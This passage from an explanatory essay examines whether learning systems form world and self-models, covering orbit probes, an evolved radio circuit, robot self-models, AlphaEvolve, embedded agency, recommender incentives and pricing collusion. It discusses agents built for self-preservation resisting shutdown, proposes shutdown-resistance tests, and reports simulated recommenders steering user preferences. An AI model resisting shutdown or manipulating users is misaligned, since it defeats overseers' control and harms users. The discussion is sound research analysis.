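Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model needs to do well on both, because a model that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on the first. For orbits, whose states vary continuously, they compare the model with an "oracle" that receives the true state.

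The orbit network had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new systems. When the team fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets based on the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), it extrapolated poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

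They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's answers. They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The poor force predictions are a firmer finding than this conclusion, which may overstate the result because a formula search always returns a formula, and when the predictions are poor, that formula may mostly fit their errors.

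The team ran similar tests on the board game Othello and on a walker moving along a short line, which Vafa, in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, compares to a frog on a row of lily pads. In Othello, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. It was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. It was trained to predict moves, which did little to make it preserve other differences between boards. MuZero can similarly drop whatever doesn't affect reward.

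A network with a low score may still have learned something about the state. An untrained transformer matched the pretrained one on R-IB and beat it on D-IB, scoring 0.843. But after both were fine-tuned to tell which colour had more tiles, the pretrained network was right 96% of the time and the other only 75%. Pretraining had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the two scores didn't capture. The probe also tests only for a world model that researchers have already specified, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

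Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the training set-up caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read positions back from the learned codes, a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't calculate a force that depends on them.

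They therefore used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. To get from Kepler to Newton, they also had to limit how much of the past it could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law for a planet at position r amounts to

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt².

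The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull, whose strength depends on GM. With a long record of positions, the network can extend an ellipse without calculating the pull. Two positions are too few to fix an ellipse by its shape alone. The network developed internal representations of force when it had only the recent past available.

The reply shows that transformers can learn something like Newton's mechanics, but it also supports the original warning. Networks can predict orbits well in different ways, and seemingly minor design choices determine which one they learn. Liu and colleagues also used simpler data, with one planet and a sun of fixed strength. And finding forces inside a network does not show that the network will use them on a new task, which is what the probe tests.

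Accurate structures from AlphaFold and Boltz-2 are therefore weak evidence that the models have learned physics, and even weaker evidence that they have learned anything about laboratories. The inductive bias probe could test this more directly. Researchers could fine-tune a protein model on small datasets in which the answers depend only on the experimental method used to study each protein, choosing proteins whose sequences give some sign of that method. If the model's answers for unrelated proteins then followed the method rather than size or family, that would be good evidence that its ontology had widened to include something about how people study molecules.

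## Hardware: the evolved radio, self-modelling robots and AlphaEvolve

AlphaFold learned from records of completed experiments. Other systems get feedback from physical equipment as they learn, so a loose wire or a worn joint can affect which designs or actions succeed. Their results can depend on hardware that nobody meant to include in the task. An evolved electronic circuit, a series of robots that model their own bodies, and Google's coding system AlphaEvolve differ in whether they represent such hardware and whether anything identifies it as their own.

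### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors that oscillated 25,000 times a second (25 kHz) without capacitors.

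He left the wiring to an evolutionary algorithm. The transistors sat on a board whose programmable switches could connect them in any combination. A computer set the switches according to one wiring plan after another, measured what each real circuit did, and bred new plans from those that scored best. The score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and a otherwise.

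Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken over two milliseconds, and k is a constant. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the first term gave evolution a starting point by rewarding any strong output, even noise. The second term is largest for a perfectly steady signal at 25 kHz. The 60 Hz limit stopped mains hum from counting as oscillation.

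Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, and an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. To score well, a signal only had to look steady for two milliseconds. If a radio signal averaged 24 kHz and its lowest reading was 95% of its highest, it would get 0.95 × 24/25, or 91%, of the maximum frequency reward.

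A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board could serve as the aerial, and an open switch as the input. The researchers confirmed the second part by accident. When someone's hand came near a circuit that did not oscillate, the circuit's output voltage often rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched earth. This is good evidence that the input was very sensitive, but weaker evidence about where the signals came from. Switching off the computers would have tested that more directly, but the paper does not report such a test.

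Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Earlier circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because current drained through it.

### What a simulation leaves out

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation. Programmers have to write down how each outside influence changes the circuit, and they include only the influences they think relevant, since including everything would take too much computation. Someone simulating an oscillator would have had no reason to include radio emissions from the computer running the experiment.

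They found only one earlier device like theirs. In 1958 Gordon Pask, a pioneer of cybernetics, demonstrated a dish of iron solution in which metal threads grew between electrodes. He gave the dish more current when it responded usefully, and in about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, though it had started with no part for detecting sound. In both devices, the components had no fixed function and responded to many physical influences.

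The argument is stronger for finding such a circuit than for reproducing one. When Layzell added a resistance to a simulation to stand in for the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked. An engineer who knew about the radio signals could presumably add those too. But a design can't score better in a simulation by using an influence that nobody has included. AlphaZero's self-play has the same limit, since no line of play can exploit the temperature of the chips.

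The radio circuit is a clear case of *exploiting*. Bird and Layzell write that it determined its own relation to the world and its own knowledge of the world, which is fair if they mean that evolution gave the circuit a new sensor. But the circuit predicts nothing, so it has no world model in the sense used here. It has no internal state that could continue to represent a computer after the signal disappeared, and it could not have adjusted if someone had moved the computers to another room.

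### Robots that work out their own shape

A robot that plans a movement has to predict where its parts will go. Engineers usually write the necessary body model by hand. A *self-model* is a body model that the robot learns, at least partly, from its own movements.

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated this on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The robot started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 candidate models that could explain the reading. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, because trying that movement would rule out the largest number of wrong models. After 16 rounds, it used the best model to work out how to walk, and then walked.

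Choosing movements in this way produced a model with the correct layout in 13 of 30 trials, compared with seven and eight for two versions that chose movements at random. With so few trials, chance could explain the gap. The results after damage are more convincing. When the engineers removed part of a leg and let the robot model itself again, its estimate of the shortened leg was wrong by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions, and it used the new model to find a different gait. However, programmers had helped a good deal by limiting every candidate model to a flat arrangement of eight limbs and, after the damage, letting only the sizes of the limbs change, so the robot could discover a shortened leg but not a low battery.

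Later robots learned their shape from cameras. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, pointed five depth cameras at a robot arm and recorded its shape in 7,888 random poses. They trained a network that takes a point in space X and the joint angles A and computes

distance = F(C(X), K(A)),

where C processes the point, K processes the angles and F combines the two. The result is zero on the arm's surface, so a planner can ask whether any part of the arm would touch an obstacle in a pose it has never tried. In simulation, the planner found a supposedly safe path in 95 of 100 tasks, and 92 of those paths really avoided the obstacle.

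The network could also help diagnose faults. Chen and colleagues unplugged one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90°. The camera images no longer matched the predicted shape, and a search for the joint angles that best explained the images kept giving about 90° for that joint, whatever the command. When they instead attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the images again failed to match, but the inferred angles agreed with the commands, which suggested that the arm's shape had changed. With 50 new examples and about eight minutes of further training, the network learned the altered body. The method assumed that only one of these two kinds of change had occurred, and the team left combinations for later work.

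Five fixed cameras cannot keep observing a robot that walks out of their view. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, gave a legged robot one forward-facing camera and a network trained in simulation. The network uses five images and a proposed command to predict how the robot's position and orientation will change. The robot compares 100 possible commands and carries out the one with the best predicted result. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) presents a method that learns a body's shape from a single ordinary camera. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, make the model easier to inspect by recovering the joints' actual axes of rotation. On a real arm, their model's median error in predicting the position of the tip was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated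 version of the standard model.

### Why faults make a body model useful

If a robot's body never changed, a predictor could represent it with fixed parameters. If an elbow motor sticks at 90°, a command of 30° leaves the forearm 60° from where the old model predicts, and a command of 60° leaves it 30° off. A command of 90° causes no error, so a robot that used only that command would never detect the fault. A model could learn a separate correction for each command, but a single state for "elbow stuck at 90°" removes all the errors, including those for commands the robot hasn't tried since the fault.

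Many such errors arise in real robots. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, lists worn motors, loose joints, drifting sensors, changed loads and replaced hands, all of which can occur without an explicit signal. Like the mood of MuZero's impatient operator, the condition of the body varies, affects the score and leaves signs in the input.

Even so, recovery from damage does not prove that a robot has a state for the damage. Chen and colleagues retrained their network so that its parameters described the new body instead of the old one, and they used a separate search procedure to diagnose the damage. The legged robot in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) is a clearer case of representing a fault. Its software describes the body as a list of ones and zeros, grouped by leg, and uses the robot's motion sensor to work out which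 entries have changed. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) points out that some robots recover without a self-model, by searching for a way of moving that still works. These methods often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the simulated one, while self-models can cope with larger changes.

A robot also can't tell from a prediction error alone what caused it. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) describes how degraded camera images distort learned self-models, so a robot with a dirty lens might conclude that its arm has bent. To distinguish a dirty lens from a bent arm, it needs other evidence, such as joint sensor readings or how objects other than the robot look. Better still, its model would include the camera as another part that can fail.

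None of these self-models includes the computer that does the planning. Hu and colleagues ran their network on a desktop graphics card, and nothing in the training would have led the network to represent that card. A robot can therefore model its legs in detail but be unable to predict what happens when someone switches off its controller.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's computers

AlphaEvolve works on the computers themselves. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic test that scores each version. Google's Gemini language models read earlier versions and their scores, then propose changes to the code. The system tests each new version, stores the results and uses the better programs in the next round of prompts. This is evolution, as in Layzell's experiment, except that a language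 model trained on a wide range of computing material proposes the mutations.

One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each incoming job. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept work even if its processors are idle, so poor choices waste capacity. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found the rule

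score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of each resource, the score is −3. If it would take 80% of the free processing capacity and 20% of the free memory, the score is −5.25. The rule therefore favours machines with plenty of room and jobs that use up both resources evenly. Engineers developed it in a simulator built from past records of Google's machines and tested it on more recent workloads. After they introduced it everywhere, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

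In a second task, AlphaEvolve sped up a *kernel*, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This one multiplies the large matrices used in training Gemini. The kernel divides each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip's memory and many other details. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to pick the size, testing candidates by timing the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. With the resulting rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The search had no access to the results for half of the matrix shapes that engineers collected, so the speed-up does not come only from fitting the test cases.

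In the third result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the design of a TPU circuit, and the chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked. Standard design software later found the same saving independently, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers regularly used the system in designing the next generation of TPUs. It also reports that the system took two days instead of months to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory.

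### Where AlphaEvolve represents hardware

AlphaEvolve involves hardware in several places, and only some of them contain a representation of it. The data-centre simulator has variables for processors and memory because engineers wrote them in. The kernel test has no model of a TPU, since it runs the code on a real one and times it. The rule the search finds may suit the chip very well without representing any part of it, much as the evolved circuit suited its laboratory.

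By Bird and Layzell's reasoning, a simulator without temperatures would give no credit to a scheduling rule that happened to keep the machines cooler, while a timed run on a real chip rewards whatever makes the code faster, even if nobody knows why. The timed run can also reward accidents of measurement, as happened with the radio's two-millisecond readings.

AlphaEvolve's language model does represent hardware. Its pretraining data included material about processors and TPUs, and engineers can add more information in prompts. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a method of computing on encrypted data. Their prompts described the chip's architecture. They tested candidate programs on 100 TPUs, and a profiler reported how each program had used memory and processing units. Within 24 hours,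 the time taken by the main operation of one encryption scheme fell from 10 to 4 milliseconds. One improvement worked because 3.5 megabytes of shared values fitted into the chip's own memory, so the program could reuse them instead of reloading them.

The feedback in that experiment included information about what the hardware was doing as well as a score, so the language model could have used it to infer why a program was slow. It could also have found some of the improvements by trying familiar tricks and keeping whatever ran faster. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model false profiler readings but accurate running times. If its proposals followed the false readings, it would be using them to represent the state of the chip.

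These tasks don't require the model to treat the chip as its own, though people describe the arrangement in such terms. Novikov and colleagues write that Gemini "optimizes its own training process", and in Google DeepMind's account Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, speaks of TPU "brains" helping to design TPU "bodies". The kernel would get the same score if it were used to train another company's model. The Gemini model that proposed the code was already trained, so a faster kernel could only benefit its successors. The language model may well have read that Gemini runs on TPUs, but the search does not reward it for making the connection.

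### Believing something about oneself

Philosophers have long studied the difference between a belief about a thing and a belief about oneself. John Perry's example is a shopper who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn bag. He believes this customer is making a mess. He stops and straightens the bag in his own trolley only when he realises that he is the customer. Perry argued that no description of the shopper, however detailed, could replace the thought "I am making a mess", because he might fail to realise that he fits the description.

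David Lewis took this further with two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Yet neither knows which god he is. Lewis concluded that belief concerns one's own position as well as what the world is like. A model that gives only P(w), the probability of each possible world w, omits the believer's position. A first-person model gives P(w, i), the probability that the world is w and the believer is individual i in it.

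Suppose two identical robots share a perfect map of their warehouse, and the map shows that robot A has a loose wheel. A robot loses one point for travelling slowly and ten for crashing, which happens if it travels fast with a loose wheel. A robot that doesn't know whether it is A or B has an expected loss of five points if it goes fast, so it goes slowly. If both robots learn which one they are, only A needs to slow down, and the average loss falls from one point to half a point. The map was already complete, so the improvement comes entirely from each robot learning which one it is.

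Some philosophers reply that the first person is not special here. People often fail to act because they know a thing under one description but not another, as when someone doesn't realise that the man next door is the new mayor. The dispute may not matter much for engineering, since both sides agree that the robot needs some link between the entry for A on the map and the wheels it controls.

In most robots, the model doesn't have to contain that link because the wiring supplies it: the planner's commands go to only one body. Perry later made a related point about people who never leave their region and talk about the weather without mentioning where. They don't need to represent the place because it never varies. Chen and colleagues likewise removed everything but the arm from their camera data, so their network could describe "the arm" without distinguishing it from any other. Explicitly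 marking one body as the robot's own becomes useful when there are several it could be.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* describes a robot that faces this problem. It sees several bodies, compares their movements with its own commands, and identifies the one that moves as commanded as itself. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body and uses the model to plan. This comes close to *representing as its own*, but "the body that moves as commanded" would also describe a machine that the robot operated by remote control. Shutdown depends on the machine that runs the planner, which may be outside the robot's body.

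### A model that has to contain its owner

A system that includes itself in its world model faces a further difficulty, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside. He can hold the whole game in his head, and since he isn't in it, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of material as the rest of it. AlphaZero is in Alexei's position, and a robot with a failing motor is in Emmy's.

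Emmy can't have a complete model of her world, because it would have to include a complete model of her. An exact record of a system's N bits of memory would take up all N, leaving no room for anything else. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, avoids this problem by being separate from its environment. It considers every environment a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI, so none of those environments contains it exactly.

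This limit rules out perfect self-models but still allows useful ones. Chen and colleagues stored their arm's shape in 1.1 megabytes, and a few bits are enough to record that a robot's battery will run out in an hour. A system could also represent the computer it runs on with a summary such as "this machine stops at noon". The summary omits almost everything about the machine, but a plan could still depend on it.

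Choosing an action is harder to include in a self-model. A planner normally treats its next action as a free input and predicts what would follow from each option, as Hu and colleagues' robot does with its 100 commands. If its model also contained the planner, it might predict with certainty which command it would choose. Every other command A would then have probability zero, and the usual formula for what would follow from it, P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A), would become 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant regard how to reason about such actions as an open problem. Engineers avoid it by leaving the planner out of the model, which is another reason why robots' self-models cover only the body.

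Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, instead propose agents that try to keep themselves working and whose sensors, decision rules and motors can all be damaged. They argue that such agents would need good models of themselves and others, and might come to protect others whose help they rely on. The first claim fits the evidence from robots, since vulnerability to damage produces the errors that a self-model reduces. Relying on the second for safety is more doubtful, because an agent built to preserve itself has a direct reason to resist being switched off, and its reason to care for people would last only as long as it depended on them. The paper sets out a framework for studying these questions but does not test it.

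### Telling representation from ownership

Accurate predictions about a machine can't show that a system represents the machine as its own, because an outside engineer could make the same predictions. Evidence of that has to come from cases where the facts about the machine stay the same and only the system's relation to it changes.

Researchers could place two identical robot bodies in view and secretly switch the connections, so that commands meant for the first move the second. A robot that only represents both bodies might keep planning for the first and record a series of strange errors. If it has a general mark for its own body, a few test movements should be enough to move that mark to the second. Everything that depends on the mark should then change together, including which body the robot steers around obstacles and which one it takes to the charger. If researchers could find the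 internal state that carries the mark, they could also shift it directly and see whether the same plans changed.

A software agent allows a similar test. Suppose it can read a notice that server 7 will stop at noon, but can find out which server it is running on only by running a command. It has the same work to save in every run, but half the runs are on server 7 and half on server 8. If the agent checks its location and saves its work early only when it is on server 7, it has connected the notice to itself. An agent that represents servers only in general would have no reason to treat the runs differently. The email test of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly compared a threat to the model with a threat to another assistant.

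Saving work early would show that the agent has the first-person belief, but not that it wants to keep running, since its instructions give it a reason to finish the job. To test whether it wants to keep running, researchers would have to remove that reason, for example by letting server 8 take over the job automatically, and see whether the agent still tried to prevent the shutdown.

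## Users and markets: recommender systems and pricing algorithms

A recommender system picks posts or videos for a person, and a pricing algorithm sets prices that customers and competitors react to. Both tasks are narrow, but the systems learn from people's reactions, which depend partly on what the systems did earlier. A user's tastes may change because of what a recommender shows, unlike the mechanics of a robot's arm, which stay the same whatever the robot predicts.

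### The next click and the next hundred

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of the cookery clips that a recommender shows and 50% of the chess clips. Each chess clip makes the user keener on chess and raises that click rate by one percentage point, up to 90%. A system that maximises the chance of the next click always shows cookery. Over ten clips, showing only cookery is also the better plan, with six expected clicks against about 5.5 for showing only chess. Over 100 clips, however, showing only chess is better, with about 82 expected clicks against 60.

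A recommender system needs to estimate the user's current tastes whether it maximises clicks over a short period or a long one. Only a system that maximises clicks over a long period benefits from predicting how its own recommendations will change those tastes, because the change affects only later clicks.

Real systems can look ahead over periods much shorter than months. Rawat describes a YouTube recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, that counted rewards over the following four to ten hours. One correction to its learning rule raised watch time by 0.85%, but the developers didn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, so the result is little evidence that the system had learned how tastes change. Facebook's training software first checks whether looking ahead is worthwhile. If no recorded feature both responds to the system's action and predicts reward, the system only needs to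 estimate each action's immediate reward. Facebook used the software to decide which notifications to send, because a notification's value can come long after it is sent.

### Reasons to respond and reasons to control

That check resembles a formal test from Everitt and colleagues, whose causal diagrams also show when an agent has a reason to *respond* to a variable. Take a small diagram of a recommender:

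- original opinions → profile → posts → clicks;
- original opinions → later opinions → clicks;
- posts → later opinions.

The recommender sees the profile, chooses the posts and receives the clicks as its reward. A variable has a *response incentive* if, under every optimal policy, some change to it would change the decision. To test for one, first delete the arrow into the decision from any useless observation. An observation X is useless if

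X ⊥ U | D, O∖X,

which means that once the decision D and the other observations O∖X are known, X carries no further information about the reward U. The colour of the user's phone might be an example. A response incentive on a variable is then possible if and only if a chain of arrows still leads from it to the decision. An incentive to control a variable requires a chain from the decision through the variable to the reward.

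| Variable | Possible reason to respond | Possible reason to control, if actual clicks count | Possible reason to control, if predicted clicks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | No | No |
| Profile | Yes | No | No |
| Later opinions | No | Yes | No |

The last column shows the redesign described earlier, in which a separate model's predicted clicks replace actual clicks as the reward. The redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered individually, so that its predictions don't include the effects of earlier posts. The posts can still change the user's opinions as a side effect, because the redesign removes the arrow from later opinions to the reward but keeps the arrow from posts to later opinions.

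One can apply these single-decision tests to a feed that runs for months by treating the choice of a whole policy as the decision and the total number of clicks as the reward.

### Incentives that training hides

A diagram shows which incentives exist, but whether a learner finds them depends on how it learns. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms whose behaviour changes their later inputs. Such changes can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts, but they can also be dangerous. In one set of hospital data, patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction and treated them less aggressively, their risk would rise and the prediction would become false.

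Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and experience. They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward is

rₜ = 1[cooperated last round] − ½ · 1[cooperates now] − ½,

where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. In any one round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating. But a learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, and the basic learners did.

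The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that has just cooperated starts the next round with an advantage, so copying tends to favour cooperators even though no learner looks ahead. Even without copying, Q-learning failed the test in three of five runs and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it credited cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had brought.

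In the main version of this game, each learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. The policy had no state that could represent the learner's future self, so this is a very clear case of *exploiting*. The training process still contained a long-term incentive, even though the individual learner's objective excluded long-term rewards.

The same team simulated a news recommender whose articles made users more interested in similar articles and affected which kinds of user came back. They compared ordinary training with population-based training of 20 recommenders, running 20 trials of each. The population-based version became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below that. The experiment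 shows that changing the training method, while keeping the same measure of success, can increase a recommender's influence on its users. It doesn't measure how susceptible real users are, because the simulated users were designed to be susceptible.

To fix this, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from one learner's influence on its users would go to another learner. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

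### Steering simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted and long-term recommenders. They described each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and these preferences started near 130°. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Preferences drifted towards whatever the user expected to find satisfying in future recommendations.

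The researchers scored each recommender's results in three ways: by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's original preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

| Preferences used to score the choices | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
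| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had roughly no value by their original preferences. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, though less. The long-term system in the last column, whose reward included all three scores, got about 30% less engagement but did far better on the other two scores. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will be like this.

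A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so it would have to estimate them. Carroll and colleagues trained a network on 7,500 simulated histories to infer preferences from choices, then trained recommenders inside that learned model. The penalty still worked, but the learned model overestimated the unpenalised system's total on the three measures as 8.91, when the true total was 6.33.

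This remedy widens the overall system by adding a component that represents how recommendations change people. If engineers later removed the penalty, a long-term recommender could use that component to learn how to steer users.

### Evidence from real platforms

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the social network X to its algorithmic or chronological feed. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved a combined measure of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching had no detectable effect on party identification or on hostility between supporters of the two parties.

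Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following on the chronological feed. Earlier experiments that only switched an algorithm off could therefore have missed a lasting influence.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers think some users had always liked celebrity content but had rarely seen it. In their account, the campaign produced evidence of this taste, and the recommender adjusted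 its recommendations to match.

These experiments confirm part of what the simulations assume, since at least on X, the feed changed people's opinions. But neither experiment compared short-sighted with long-term training, or showed that a system had learned to change users because doing so increased its reward. Luo and colleagues think their recommender discovered preferences that already existed, which is nearly the opposite of what Carroll and colleagues simulated. The claim that long-term training produces more manipulation still rests mainly on simulations and reasoning about incentives.

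### Two sellers with a table of prices

A seller's algorithm has to deal with rivals as well as customers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

q₁ = e^{(2−p₁)/0.25} / [e^{(2−p₁)/0.25} + e^{(2−p₂)/0.25} + 1],

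and its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain in a single period by changing its own price, is about 1.47. The price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.93.

When both sellers charge high prices, either can earn more in that period by undercutting the other. If both charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.62, its profit rises to 0.355 and the other's falls to 0.236.

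Each algorithm chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations. Its knowledge was a table with one cell for each price in each situation, or 3,375 in total. After charging price a in situation s and earning profit r, it updated one cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next situation, α is the speed of learning, and δ = 0.95 is the weight on the next period. The algorithms first chose prices at random and experimented less over time.

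The pricing algorithms settled on prices well above the competitive level. In the main case, they earned 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring, which raised profit per period from the competitive level of 0.22 to about 0.32. The share was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out why neither algorithm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the algorithm that made it. When they reduced δ to 0.35, so that later losses hardly mattered, the share of extra profit fell to 16%. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high by punishing cuts, although nobody had told the algorithms to collude and they couldn't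 communicate.

### The dispute over punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and got the same high prices. The response to a forced cut also reappeared in almost every pair. But when they forced one seller to raise its price, the other responded with a cut in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

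Calvano and colleagues also saw this: in 92% of their sessions, prices returned to the usual level from every possible starting point, which they interpreted as a habit of restarting cooperation. They also pointed out that after a small price cut, both sellers cut further before recovering, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their usual level. The price-rise test is a problem for their interpretation, since punishing a rival for charging more does nothing to discourage undercutting. A threat to punish every departure from the usual price could still discourage it, so evidence about whether the threat works is stronger.

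Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore calculated the most profitable response to each algorithm's fixed strategy. A single-period cut of the kind Calvano and colleagues had forced lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best available deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average. The algorithms kept prices high because they had never found this deviation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also proves that such learners can lock in high prices when they stop experimenting, even though those prices are generally not an equilibrium.

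Profitable deviations were much more common in the newer simulations. In about half of the sessions Calvano and colleagues examined, neither algorithm could have profited by deviating from the prices they had settled on, but this was true of only one of the 1,024 newer pairs. The newer pairs were trained for a fixed two million steps with regular restarts, rather than until their behaviour settled, which may explain some of the difference.

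Critics also doubt that this would happen in a real market. Learning took about 850,000 periods on average at the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, which is 97 years for a shop that changes prices hourly. *Artificial Collusion* argues that sellers would also have to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), high prices disappear with enough random experimentation, and there is little evidence that many firms use Q-learning. The simulations robustly produce high prices, but this is weak evidence about what shops' software does now.

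### A rival, or a record of its last price

The table includes the rival's last price because programmers made it part of every situation. It contains nothing about the rival's costs, plans or identity. Calvano and colleagues write that the algorithm treats a rival's actions like any other relevant variable. Q-learning stores only how much profit tends to follow each choice. The rival's reactions affect those numbers, but the algorithm doesn't predict the rival's next price.

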